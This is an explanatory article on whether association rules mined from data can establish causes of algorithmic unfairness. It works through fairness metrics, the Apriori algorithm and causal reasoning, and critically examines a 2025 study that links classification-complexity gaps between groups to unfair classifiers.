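# Can association rules mined from data show what causes algorithmic unfairness?

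## Association rules, fairness metrics and what a causal claim adds

Association rule mining finds patterns of the form "if X, then Y" in a table of records by counting how often X and Y occur together. It began in retail, where each record listed the contents of one customer's basket. Researchers now also use it to study algorithmic fairness, which concerns whether automated decisions disadvantage some groups of people. In this work, a record may describe a person, with Y a decision about that person, or a whole dataset, with Y meaning that a classifier trained on it was unfair. These patterns show that X and Y occur together, but people who want fairer classifiers usually need to know what would happen if they changed X.

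Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *Uncovering Fairness through Data Complexity as an Early Indicator*, mined rules from 73 datasets. In 33 of them, two groups of people differed widely in one measure of how hard the data are to classify, and 32 of those 33 datasets yielded unfair classifiers. An engineer might therefore propose editing a new dataset to remove the difference between the groups, expecting a fair classifier. This could work, but it could also fail completely even though the count is correct. For example, the data collectors may have recorded too few people from one group, and this shortage may have both made the group's data harder to classify and, separately, made the classifier err more often on that group. Removing the difference in difficulty would then leave the shortage and its harm in place. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues caution that their rules do not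 establish strict causality.

### Three ways to measure unfairness between groups

A binary classifier is a function that takes recorded facts about a case and returns one of two predictions. A bank's classifier might use an applicant's income and credit history to predict whether she will repay a loan. A learning algorithm builds the function from training data, which are past cases with known outcomes, called labels. In fairness research, one of the two values counts as favourable, such as the one that gets an applicant a loan or a job. Researchers use a characteristic such as sex or race to divide people into a privileged group, which they take to be advantaged, and an unprivileged group. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is favourable.

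Group fairness metrics compare the two groups' rates of decisions or errors. The counts below are invented, with 100 people in each group.

| Group and true label | Favourable prediction | Unfavourable prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, favourable label | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Privileged, unfavourable label | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Unprivileged, favourable label | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Unprivileged, unfavourable label | 6 | 54 | 60 |

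The base rates are 60% and 40%. Three comparisons follow from the table:

- The statistical parity difference is the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions minus the privileged group's. Here it is 30/100 − 60/100 = −0.30.
- The equal opportunity difference is the same subtraction among people whose true label is favourable: 24/40 − 48/60 = −0.20.
- Predictive parity holds if a favourable prediction is equally reliable in both groups. It is: 24 of 30 such predictions are correct in the unprivileged group and 48 of 60 in the privileged, 80% each. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues express the same condition through the share of favourable predictions that are wrong, the false discovery rate, which is 20% in both.

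So one classifier is unfair to the unprivileged group by two metrics and fair by another. The textbook chapter *Classification* sorts the dozens of proposed fairness criteria into three families, and each of these metrics belongs to a different one. Independence requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups. Separation requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true label, and equal opportunity requires this only for people whose true label is favourable. Sufficiency requires that people with the same prediction be equally likely to have a favourable true label whichever group they belong to, and predictive parity requires this only for favourable predictions.

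Differing base rates account for much of the conflict. A classifier that got every label in the table right would still give favourable predictions to 60% of the privileged group and 40% of the unprivileged, a statistical parity difference of −0.20, while the other two metrics would show no gap. According to *Classification*, even the best possible predictor, if imperfect, will generally have different error rates in groups with different base rates. Anyone mining rules about unfairness has to choose a metric and a cut-off before recording anything as "unfair", and a property of the data may be associated with unfairness by one metric but not by another.

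Metrics that use labels also inherit any errors in the labels. If a bank's records mark reliable borrowers from the unprivileged group as defaulters, the equal opportunity calculation excludes those borrowers.

### How a rule miner counts

Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, introduced the best-known algorithm for the job, Apriori. Their illustration of a rule was that 98% of customers who buy tires and auto accessories also get automotive services done. The "if" part of a rule is its antecedent and the "then" part its consequent. Each part is a set of items, where an item is a yes-or-no fact about a record. Three numbers describe a rule X → Y:

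- support, the share of all records that have both X and Y;
- confidence, the share of the records with X that also have Y;
- lift, the confidence divided by the overall share of records with Y.

A lift of 1 means that Y is as common among records with X as in the whole table. The rule about the 33 datasets has support 0.44, confidence 0.97 and lift 1.73. Dividing the confidence by the lift gives the share of all 73 datasets that yielded unfair classifiers, about 56%, so roughly 9 of the 40 datasets without the property also yielded unfair classifiers.

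Fifty items can form more than a quadrillion sets, too many to check one by one. Apriori avoids checking them all by using the fact that every subset of a frequent set is also frequent. Suppose six datasets have the following properties, and an analyst requires a set to occur in at least three of them and a rule to have a confidence of at least 0.8.

| Dataset | Large complexity gap | Small sample | Missing values | Unfair classifier |
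|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | | yes |
| 3 | yes | | | yes |
| 4 | | yes | | yes |
| 5 | | yes | | |
| 6 | | | yes | |

Apriori first counts single items. The gap occurs three times, a small sample four times, an unfair classifier four times and missing values once, so the algorithm drops missing values and never counts any combination that contains them. It then pairs the remaining items and counts again. Gap and unfair occur together three times, as do small sample and unfair, but gap and small sample occur together only twice, so the algorithm drops that pair. The only possible triple contains that pair, so it cannot be frequent either, and the search stops without counting it.

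The algorithm turns each surviving pair into two rules, one in each direction, and calculates each rule's confidence by dividing the pair's count by the antecedent's count. "Gap → unfair" has a confidence of 3/3, while "small sample → unfair" and the two reversed rules each have 3/4. Only "gap → unfair" meets the confidence threshold. It has a support of 0.5 and a lift of 1 ÷ (4/6) = 1.5.

The reversed rule, "unfair → gap", has the same lift, because lift is always the same in both directions. The rule "gap → unfair" was kept instead only because fewer datasets have a gap than are unfair. The procedure doesn't test which of the two came first or whether one produced the other. Rules also don't necessarily chain together as causes in a sequence might. Agrawal and Srikant point out that X → Y and Y → Z can both hold while X → Z fails to reach the required confidence.

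Fairness researchers apply this procedure to different kinds of data. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), each record describes a person and a classifier's prediction for them, and the rules link group membership and other traits to that prediction. The method runs Apriori separately for each sex, each race and their combinations, so that the support threshold does not favour rules about the largest groups. It then tests whether the rate of the prediction differs significantly between people who have the group trait and otherwise similar people who lack it.

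*Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) instead puts the group label in the consequent, to find which traits distinguish a minority. The mined rules broadly agreed with a ranking from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The paper presents this agreement as reinforcing the "structural origin" of the disparity. If "origin" means cause, the methods don't support that claim. Both summarise associations in the same records, so a common cause missing from those records would make both results misleading.

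### Seeing X and setting X

Li, Le and colleagues (2015), in *From Observational Studies to Causal Rule Mining*, give the example of pizza and garlic bread. Customers buy them together, most likely because of a meal deal, and neither purchase causes the other. A causal claim implies more than an association does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the core idea is that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way is a way of changing E.

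The right way to manipulate a variable is through an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines as setting the variable by a process that overrides its usual causes without changing how anything else works. For example, low atmospheric pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the needle's position is associated with storms. Turning the needle by hand at random moments breaks that association, because the needle has no effect on the weather. Someone who checks the pressure first and turns the needle to match will find the association intact, and may wrongly conclude that the needle affects the weather. A manipulation can also affect the outcome by a separate route, as when a useless pill speeds recovery through the placebo effect. An engineer who closes a complexity gap by deleting difficult records runs this risk, since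 the deletions also change the size of the group and perhaps its base rate.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where X is observed, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to set X. The confidence of a mined rule estimates P(Y | X), but the engineer's proposal depends on P(Y | do(X)), and the two can differ widely. *Causal Models* describes a woman whose potassium deficiency makes her more likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana of her own accord, but 0.26 if an intervention makes her eat one, which is the same as her average over all days.

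Working out P(Y | do(X)) without performing the intervention requires assumptions about which variables affect which. A causal graph is a diagram of these assumptions, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. "Directly" is relative to the variables in the diagram, because adding an intermediate variable can turn a direct effect into an indirect one. Intervening on X erases the arrows that point into X and leaves the others unchanged.

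*Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* describes the three basic ways a third variable C can relate to X and Y, and the effect of adjusting for C in each. Adjusting for C means comparing only cases with the same value of C. The dataset examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Role of C | Graph | Example | Effect of adjusting for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | X ← C → Y | Undersampling a group (C) widens the complexity gap (X) and separately produces unfairness (Y) | Blocks the non-causal path between X and Y |
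| Mediator | X → C → Y | Undersampling a group (X) widens the complexity gap (C), which produces unfairness (Y) | Hides the effect that X has through C |
| Collider | X → C ← Y | A curator admits a dataset to a collection (C) if it has a large gap (X) or a record of unfair results (Y) | Opens a misleading association between X and Y |

An analyst who adjusts for every available variable to be safe can therefore make an estimate worse. The collider is especially easy to overlook because it can cause bias even when nobody deliberately adjusts for it. Mining rules only from datasets in the curator's collection biases the estimate in the same way.

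Undersampling appears in both the confounder row and the mediator row, and whether the engineer's proposal would work depends on which row is right. Closing the gap removes the harm if the gap is the mediator, but achieves nothing if undersampling is a confounder and the gap itself has no effect. A rule that links the gap to unfairness can have identical support, confidence and lift in either case. Recording the undersampling helps, because in the confounder graph the gap and unfairness are unrelated among datasets with equal undersampling. But more data cannot resolve every ambiguity. *Causal Models* shows that X → Y → Z, the same sequence reversed, and X ← Y → Z all imply the same pattern of dependence among the three variables, so only further assumptions or an intervention can separate them. An ecology paper, *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*,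 concludes more generally that predicting the effect of an intervention requires either experimental evidence or an explicit causal model that includes unobserved common causes.

### Two causal questions about unfairness

People discussing algorithmic fairness often confuse two causal questions. One is whether a property of the data causes a disparity between groups. The other is whether group membership causes the decision a person receives.

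When the suspected cause is a property of the data, the cases to compare are datasets. The intervention is to edit the data and retrain the classifier, and the outcome is a fairness metric, which is defined only for groups. When the suspected cause is group membership, the cases are people, the classifier normally stays the same, and the outcome is a single prediction, such as whether a bank would still have refused a woman if she had been a man. The rule about 33 datasets is relevant to the first kind of cause. The rules in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* are relevant to the second, because each record is a person. A strong rule about one kind of cause is poor evidence about the other.

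A protected attribute can cause individual decisions without producing a disparity between groups, and a disparity can arise without the attribute directly causing any decision. Suppose a hiring classifier prefers women for nursing posts and men for engineering posts. Sex then causes many individual decisions, but if the preferences balance out, men and women receive offers at the same rate, and there is no statistical parity gap for any property of the data to explain. Or suppose a lender's classifier uses income and bank branch but has no access to an applicant's group. Faulty records at one branch marked good borrowers as defaulters, so the classifier learned to refuse that branch's customers, most of whom belong to the unprivileged group. The labelling error causes the disparity, and changing an applicant's group while keeping her income and branch the same would not change her result.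 Her group would still be an indirect cause of the refusal if it influenced which branch she uses, with the branch as a mediator.

The two questions also differ in how easy they are to test. A researcher can edit a dataset and retrain as often as the computing budget allows, but nobody can randomly assign race or sex to loan applicants. Philosophers disagree about whether a causal claim requires that the corresponding intervention be possible in some sense. Deleting the group column from the training data is no substitute for random assignment. *Classification* explains that many features that each correlate slightly with group membership can together reveal it, so a classifier trained without the column can end up essentially the same as one trained with it.

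## The study that mined rules linking data complexity to unfairness

The rule about 33 datasets comes from an experiment that Suárez Ferreira and colleagues published in April 2025. They wanted to know which flaws in data make one group of people harder to classify than another, and whether that difference goes together with unfair predictions. They generated 73 artificial datasets, nearly all with a deliberate flaw, and measured the difference in classification difficulty between two groups in each one. They then trained classifiers on every dataset, mined the results for rules, and checked the rules on 30 real classification problems.

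### Datasets with deliberate flaws

The artificial datasets describe simulated people. Each person has a group, A; some resources, R, that directly affect the outcome; other attributes, Q, which A or R may influence; and a label, Y. For a lender, R might be income, Q the applicant's neighbourhood, and Y whether the applicant repaid. A generator that Baumann and colleagues proposed in 2023 can add a bias mechanism, a process that distorts the data, and vary its strength. Historical bias makes the simulated groups actually differ in R, Q or Y, as past discrimination might. Measurement bias distorts only the recorded values of R or Y. Undersampling removes members of one group, either regardless of their R or depending on it. The generator can also leave R out of the dataset.

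Five kinds of bias (historical bias on R, Q or Y, and measurement bias on R or Y) each come in twelve strengths, which makes 60 datasets. Another seven use plain undersampling, and four use undersampling that depends on R. One more dataset lacks R, and one has no flaw.

The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on each dataset. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and separates the classes with a straight boundary. A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests. The nearest-neighbour method gives a case the majority label among the ten training cases most like it. The researchers scored each classifier with ten-fold cross-validation. They trained it on nine tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth, repeated this until every tenth had served as the test set, and averaged the results. They measured each classifier on three fairness metrics (statistical parity,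 equal opportunity and predictive parity), which gave nine results per dataset. They counted any result outside the range from −0.1 to 0.1 as unfair.

A complexity metric measures how hard the classes in a labelled dataset are to separate. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) catalogues 22 of them. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues dropped eight that might rely on different features in different groups or that depend on the number of dimensions in the data. They computed the other 14 separately for each group in each dataset. The complexity gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' values on a metric, and each gap above 0.1 became an item for the rule miner, Apriori.

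These choices discard some information. The gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which group's data are harder, and an "unfair" result may disadvantage either group. The rules therefore cannot confirm the natural reading that classifiers treat a group badly when its data are harder. A gap of 0.11 also counts the same as a gap of 0.5, while a gap of 0.09 doesn't count.

### What the four metrics in the rules measure

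Only four of the 14 metrics appear in any rule: C2, N1, L3 and density.

C2 measures class imbalance, which is how unequal the numbers of favourable and unfavourable labels are. Lorena and colleagues define it for any number of classes by comparing the size of each class with the size of the rest of the data. If there are two classes and the base rate is p, the two comparisons are p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p. Their average is the imbalance ratio, IR, and C2 is 1 − 1/IR. This works out as

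C2 = 1 − 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²).

| Base rate | C2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.08 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.28 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.53 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.78 |

C2 therefore depends only on the base rate. The most frequent rules link a C2 gap to unfairness by statistical parity, so they link unequal base rates to unequal rates of favourable predictions. Even a perfect classifier shows a statistical parity difference when base rates differ, so this link follows almost arithmetically and the researchers were likely to find it.

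The match isn't perfect, because C2 compares base rates only indirectly. Groups with base rates of 19% and 23% have a C2 gap just above 0.1, but a perfect classifier would count as fair because the rates differ by only 4 percentage points. Groups with base rates of 60% and 40% have no C2 gap, because both rates are equally far from 50%, yet a perfect classifier would count as unfair. Some of the datasets that were unfair without a C2 gap may be cases like this. An engineer who has the labels can avoid both problems by subtracting one base rate from the other.

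C1, another of the 14 metrics, also measures class imbalance and depends only on the base rate, through a formula based on entropy. It appears in no rule. For two groups with base rates of 50% and 35%, the gap is 0.17 in C2 and 0.07 in C1, so only the C2 gap exceeds the cut-off of 0.1. Whether class imbalance appears in the rules therefore depends partly on which formula is used.

N1 is the fraction of borderline points. To calculate it, a program joins all the cases into one network using the shortest possible total length of line, then finds the share of cases joined directly to a case of the other class. Suppose six borrowers are evenly spaced along an income scale, and the four poorest defaulted while the two richest repaid. Each line joins two neighbours, and only the fourth and fifth poorest borrowers are joined to someone of the other class, so N1 is 2/6. If a clerk wrongly records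 the third poorest borrower as having repaid, four of the six become borderline and N1 doubles to 4/6. Lorena and colleagues warn about this sensitivity to wrong labels. A large gap in N1 between groups could mean that the classes overlap more in one group, or only that someone recorded that group's labels less carefully.

L3 measures how badly a straight boundary fits the data. To compute it, a program trains a linear classifier on the data, creates new cases by blending random pairs from the same class, and records the share of new cases the classifier gets wrong. L3 tends to be high when the boundary between the classes curves inward.

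The density metric links every two cases within a distance of 0.15 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then deletes the links between cases of opposite classes. Its value is 1 minus the share of all possible links that remain, so a high value means that the data are sparse or the classes are mixed. Lorena and colleagues expect distances other than 0.15 to suit some datasets better.

Base rates also influence density and N1, so the four metrics are not separate lines of evidence. If nearness were unrelated to class, a group with a base rate of 50% would lose half of its links in the deletion step, while a group with a base rate of 10% would lose only 18%. The balanced group would then look harder by density and easier by C2. Because the study uses absolute gaps, it would count both differences as gaps despite their opposite directions. N1 also tends to be lower where one class is rare,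 since few cases have a neighbour from the rare class.

### What each flaw did to the gaps and to fairness

The researchers switched each bias mechanism on themselves, so their results by scenario do record effects of the mechanisms, at least within the simulation.

| Bias mechanism | Datasets | Complexity gaps | Fairness results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Near zero | Fair |
| Measurement bias on R | 12 | Near zero | Fair |
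| R omitted | 1 | Near zero | Fair |
| Undersampling of one group | 7 | Among the largest | Almost all fair |
| Undersampling that depends on R | 4 | Among the largest | The most severe violations, mostly of predictive parity |
| Measurement bias on Y | 12 | Moderate | Strongly negative statistical parity, with growing disparities by the other metrics |
| Historical bias on R | 12 | Nearly the same pattern as measurement bias on Y | Strongly negative statistical parity |
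| Historical bias on Y | 12 | Nearly the same pattern as measurement bias on Y | Strongly negative statistical parity |
| Historical bias on Q | 12 | Large, especially in C2 and density | Strongly negative statistical parity |

The twelve datasets with measurement bias on R and the one without R were flawed but had almost no gap by any metric. Their classifiers were also fair, which fits the idea that gaps and unfairness occur together. But someone checking the data for gaps would have missed the flaws in all thirteen datasets, and Suárez Ferreira and colleagues point out that the absence of gaps doesn't imply the absence of bias.

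The gaps are also a poor guide to which flaw is present. Measurement bias on Y, historical bias on R and historical bias on Y left nearly the same pattern of gaps and similar fairness results, though their remedies would differ a good deal. If a clerk recorded the outcomes wrongly, someone could correct the records, but if past discrimination left one group with lower incomes, the income records may be accurate, leaving nothing to correct.

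The results for plain undersampling fit the study's hypothesis poorly. Undersampling produced some of the largest gaps between groups in the experiment, mainly in metrics that describe each case's local surroundings, yet almost all of the fairness results stayed within the acceptable range. None of the metrics that undersampling affected most appears in a rule. So groups can differ greatly in difficulty without unfairness, and the kind of difficulty seems to matter more than the amount.

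### The 24 rules on artificial and real data

Apriori used only combinations that occurred in at least eight of the 73 datasets (a 10% threshold). The researchers kept all 24 rules from complexity gaps to unfairness with a lift above 1, regardless of confidence. The antecedent is a C2 gap in nine rules, an N1 gap in seven, a density gap in three, both a C2 gap and a density gap in three, and an L3 gap in two.

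For the real data, the researchers collected 30 problems, each with one protected attribute that divides people into two groups. They computed the same gaps and fairness metrics and recalculated the support, confidence and lift of the 24 rules. The table shows counts for ten of the rules, calculated from the researchers' percentages. The first row is the rule about 33 datasets. The last column gives the probability of getting at least the observed count if the gap and unfairness were unrelated.

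| Gap → unfair by (classifier) | Artificial data | Lift | Real data | Lift | Probability by chance, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 → statistical parity (tree) | 32 of 33 | 1.73 | 12 of 18 | 1.43 | 0.0092 |
| C2 → statistical parity (logistic) | 32 of 33 | 1.65 | 16 of 18 | 1.33 | 0.0027 |
| C2 → equal opportunity (logistic) | 18 of 33 | 1.42 | 12 of 18 | 1.33 | 0.030 |
| C2 → equal opportunity (neighbours) | 9 of 33 | 1.05 | 10 of 18 | 1.39 | 0.038 |
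| C2 → predictive parity (tree) | 9 of 33 | 1.11 | 14 of 18 | 1.37 | 0.0061 |
| N1 → equal opportunity (neighbours) | 10 of 11 | 3.49 | 5 of 9 | 1.39 | 0.23 |
| N1 → statistical parity (tree) | 9 of 11 | 1.46 | 8 of 9 | 1.90 | 0.0035 |
| N1 → statistical parity (logistic) | 9 of 11 | 1.39 | 9 of 9 | 1.50 | 0.012 |
| Density → statistical parity (neighbours) | 9 of 9 | 1.78 | 3 of 3 | 2.14 | 0.090 |
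| L3 → statistical parity (logistic) | 8 of 10 | 1.36 | 9 of 12 | 1.12 | 0.35 |

All 24 rules kept a lift above 1 on the real data, which is the best evidence in the study that some association exists outside the simulation. Some rules transferred to the real data better than others. The rule with the highest lift on the artificial data, which links an N1 gap to unequal opportunity under the nearest-neighbour method, held in 10 of 11 artificial cases but only 5 of 9 real ones. The link between C2 and statistical parity under logistic regression transferred better. Of the 18 real problems with a C2 gap, 16 were unfair, compared with 4 of the 12 without one.

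### How much association the counts establish

Lift is a poor guide to which of these rules deserve the most trust, because its maximum depends on how common the consequent is. Lift is confidence divided by the consequent's share of all datasets, and confidence cannot exceed 1. Of the 30 real problems, 20 were unfair by statistical parity under logistic regression, so no rule with that consequent could have a lift above 1.5. Only 14 were unfair by the same metric under the nearest-neighbour method, which allows a lift of up to 2.14. The density rule has a lift of 2.14, the highest in the real data, and Suárez Ferreira and colleagues single it out as suggesting "a strong dependency", but it is based on three problems. The N1 rule is based on nine problems, all of them unfair, and has a lift of 1.5, the maximum for its consequent.

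Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, describe another measure, leverage, which is the difference between the observed and the expected share of joint occurrences. Leverage ranks the same rules differently. If density gaps and unfairness were unrelated, an average of 1.4 of the three problems with a density gap would be unfair. All three were, which is 1.6 more than expected. The rule from C2 to statistical parity under logistic regression has a lower lift, but it accounts for 4 more problems than expected.

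Some of the 24 rules barely exceed chance, even on the artificial data. Nineteen of the 73 datasets were unfair by equal opportunity under the nearest-neighbour method. A C2 gap was present in 33 datasets and coincided with this unfairness 9 times, while an unrelated property present in as many datasets would do so 8.6 times on average. The researchers kept this as a rule because its lift, 1.05, is above 1. Three other rules have lifts of only 1.11. Requiring a lift above 1 does exclude negative associations, which can otherwise dominate the results. Hämäläinen and Webb cite a benchmark dataset in which the top 197 million rules by support and confidence all linked things that occurred together less often than chance would predict.

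Other rules are redundant. Every artificial dataset with a density gap also had a C2 gap, so "C2 and density" picks out the same nine datasets as "density" alone, and the same is true of the three real problems. Hämäläinen and Webb advise removing such superfluous variables because they obscure the real dependency. The redundancy matters for the paper's conclusion that combinations such as overlap plus imbalance often pose the greatest risks. No mined rule combines C2 with a measure of overlap such as N1, though Lorena and colleagues recommend reading the two together because imbalance does more harm where classes overlap. The only combination that was mined, C2 with density, adds nothing to density alone.

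The figures for the artificial data also depend on how many versions of each scenario the researchers chose to generate. Fourteen of the datasets (those with no flaw, with measurement bias on R or without R) had no gaps and no unfair results. Without these 14, the rule from C2 to statistical parity under decision trees would still have held in 32 of 33 cases, but its lift would have dropped from 1.73 to 1.40. Generating more of them would have raised the lift above 1.73. The 73 datasets are not a random sample from a wider population, so their lift does not estimate a population value.

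The real problems allow a more informative check. Fisher's exact test gives the probabilities in the table's last column. Imagine writing "unfair" on 20 cards and "fair" on 10, shuffling them, and dealing one to each of the 30 problems. Sometimes the 18 problems with a C2 gap will receive 16 or more of the "unfair" cards by luck. The test computes how often:

[C(20,16)·C(10,2) + C(20,17)·C(10,1) + C(20,18)·C(10,0)] / C(30,18) ≈ 0.0027,

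where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This probability is the p-value. For the rule from N1 to equal opportunity under the nearest-neighbour method it is 0.23, so luck would produce a result at least that good almost a quarter of the time.

A small p-value means less when a researcher tests many rules. In an example from Hämäläinen and Webb, up to 500 of 10,000 spurious patterns can be expected to pass a test at the usual threshold of 0.05. The 14 gaps and nine fairness results in this study could form more than eight million different rules, although Apriori avoids counting most of them. Testing on separate data reduces the problem, because only the 24 rules the search found go on to the second test.

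Twenty-four tests still need a correction for multiple testing. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/24, or 0.0021. No rule passes, though the rule from C2 to statistical parity under logistic regression comes close, with a p-value of 0.0027. This correction is strict, especially for rules that overlap as much as these do. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted rules, here to 5%. Six rules pass it. Three link a C2 gap to statistical parity (one for each classifier), two link an N1 gap to statistical parity, and one links a C2 gap to predictive parity. None of the rules about equal opportunity passes.

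Even these results are somewhat too favourable, because the tests treat the 30 problems as independent. The problems come from only 24 named datasets, and two problems that use the same records are likely to share some of their gaps and fairness results.

The dependence is much worse in the artificial data, where twelve versions of one scenario are closer to repeated measurements than to twelve separate observations. A Fisher test would give a p-value of about two in a hundred billion for the rule from C2 to statistical parity under decision trees, but only by treating all 73 datasets as independent. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) offers a way to test rules on the data that produced them. The method compares the mined patterns with those in many randomised copies of the data, then applies the standard corrections. The result depends on what the analyst shuffles,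 as Hämäläinen and Webb also warn.

A test that shuffled whole scenarios would respect the dependence here. The five scenarios have twelve versions each, so there are 120 ways to rearrange their sets of fairness results. Three of the scenarios have nearly the same gaps and similar fairness results, so the six arrangements that leave the other two in place (5% of the total) would reproduce the observed association almost unchanged. The test could therefore hardly give any of the rules a p-value much below 0.05, however many strengths of each flaw the researchers had generated.

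The association between C2 gaps and statistical parity is therefore reasonably well supported, mostly by the real data, and it is also the one we would expect from the arithmetic of base rates. The N1 rules for statistical parity are more interesting, since N1 doesn't depend on the base rate alone, but they rest on nine real problems with an N1 gap. The counts give little support to the rules that involve equal opportunity, density or L3.

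### A second study, of health data

Leal, Rodrigues and colleagues pursued a similar idea in Brazil, also in 2025, in *Can Data Complexity Measures Detect Pre-Training Bias in Machine Learning?* They examined two health datasets. The first has 11,000 artificial records of people with a possible diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression, and the second has just under 600 records of real patients in India, some with liver disease. They split the first by sex and by race and the second by sex, then computed complexity metrics for each part. They combined these into scores for three families of metrics, based on single features, linear separation and neighbourhoods.

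In the psychiatric data, complexity scores were higher for women than for men and for non-white than for white people. In the liver data, women's records scored higher on the linear separation and neighbourhood measures, while men's scored about 1% higher on the feature measures. Leal and colleagues compared these differences with existing measures of bias in data, such as how much the rate of a diagnosis differs between groups. They concluded that complexity metrics can reflect bias against particular groups, but called their results preliminary.

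This is weak support for the rules. The researchers trained no classifiers, so the study cannot show whether the group with harder data received less fair predictions. The measures of bias also did not all agree. For sex in the psychiatric data, a measure on which positive values indicate disparity was −0.182. The liver data include 142 women and 441 men, and the undersampling scenario in the artificial experiment suggests that having few records can by itself make a group look harder to classify. Some of the difference between women and men may therefore only reflect group size.

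### Causal wording and the stated limitation

Suárez Ferreira and colleagues describe complexity gaps sometimes as warnings of unfairness and sometimes as causes of it. In the title and abstract, they call complexity an "early indicator" of unfairness. In the introduction, however, they hypothesize that differences in complexity "lead to unfairness", and in their discussion of the real data they report that such differences "consistently drive fairness disparities across multiple algorithms". In the general discussion, they write that undersampling and historical bias raised complexity gaps, and that these gaps "consistently led to" greater disparities. Their results for plain undersampling contradict this, because the gaps were large and nearly all of the predictions were fair.

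An association is enough to serve as a warning. A team that sees a large C2 gap in a new dataset has reason to check its classifier for unequal rates of favourable predictions, whatever produced the gap. The team would still have to find the source of the problem, which, according to the paper, can't be diagnosed from complexity alone.

The paper suggests that teams who find excessive imbalance could add or remove records, or generate synthetic ones, to "rectify class proportions", and that feature engineering might help where one group's classes overlap more. This advice assumes that the gap between groups contributes to the unfairness and is not just another product of the bias mechanism. The study did not test this assumption by closing the gap in a dataset and retraining.

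The researchers are cautious about claiming strict causality, and they propose re-running the experiments after removing particular sources of complexity to see whether fairness improves. Retraining on the edited data could test the causal claim directly, provided that the edit removes the complexity without changing anything else that affects fairness.

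## Why a strong rule can have no causal effect behind it

Until someone runs that experiment, the rules are the only evidence for a causal effect. Even a rule as strong as the one that held for 32 of the 33 artificial datasets with a C2 gap can arise when the gap has no effect on fairness.

### From a lift above 1 to a prima facie cause

The overall share of unfair datasets, P(Y), is a weighted average of the share among datasets with a gap and the share among datasets without one:

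P(Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) + P(not X) · P(Y | not X).

A rule has a lift above 1 exactly when P(Y | X) is higher than P(Y | not X). This is because a lift above 1 means that P(Y | X) is higher than P(Y), and P(Y) is a weighted average of P(Y | X) and P(Y | not X), so it lies between them. For the rule about the 33 datasets, 97% of datasets with a gap were unfair, compared with 56% of all datasets and 22.5% of those without a gap.

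Several philosophers have tried to define causes as events that raise the probability of other events. Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, calls B a prima facie ("at first sight") cause of A if B happens earlier than A and A is more likely given B than it is overall. One of his examples covers 818 people, 279 of them inoculated against cholera. About 99% of the inoculated people escaped the disease, compared with 92% of everyone. The association rule "inoculated → not attacked" therefore has a lift of only 1.08, lower than all but one of the 24 fairness rules. But lift can be small even when the difference in risk is large. In this example, 12% of the people without inoculation caught cholera, compared with 1% of those with it.

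Complexity gaps satisfy the condition about time. A program can compute them from the labelled data before any training, and a classifier's mistakes cannot alter the dataset it learned from. This largely rules out reverse causation, but not completely, because many real datasets record earlier decisions. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) gives the examples of a rejected job applicant, whose performance nobody measures, and a refused borrower, who never gets the chance to repay. If an earlier classifier wrongly refused many people from one group, its unfairness helped shape the data behind the new gap. It may also make the next classifier unfair, in which case the old decisions are a common cause of the new gap and the new unfairness.

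A rule from a gap to unfairness thus identifies a prima facie cause. Suppes accepted that such a cause may be spurious, which it is if cases can be grouped by what happened before it so that, within each group, it makes no difference to the probability of the effect. For example, among days with the same atmospheric pressure, the barometer reading makes no difference to the probability of a storm. Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, applied Suppes's conditions to records of decisions about people and described the conditions as necessary but not sufficient for causation.

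### A common cause can produce the whole rule

Suppose that 50 of 100 datasets have label bias, meaning someone recorded one group's outcomes wrongly. A complexity gap appears in 40 of the biased datasets and 10 of the others. Classifiers are unfair on 80% of the biased datasets and 20% of the others, and the gap makes no difference to either figure.

| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | 32 of 40 unfair | 8 of 10 unfair |
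| No label bias | 2 of 10 unfair | 8 of 40 unfair |
| All datasets | 34 of 50 unfair | 16 of 50 unfair |

A rule miner given only the bottom row will find the rule "gap → unfair", with a confidence of 34/50 = 0.68. Half of all datasets are unfair, so the lift is 0.68/0.5 = 1.36. The rule has this lift because 80% of the datasets with a gap have label bias, and label bias makes them unfair.

An intervention on the gap breaks that connection. If someone gave every dataset a gap without touching the labels, half of the datasets would still have label bias, so

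P(unfair | do(gap)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The same calculation gives 0.5 if someone removes every gap, so the causal effect is zero. Closing the gap in the 50 datasets that have one would leave the number of unfair classifiers among them at 34, though an engineer who trusted the rule might expect it to fall to 16. Correcting the labels in the 50 biased datasets would reduce the number of unfair classifiers among those from 40 to 10.

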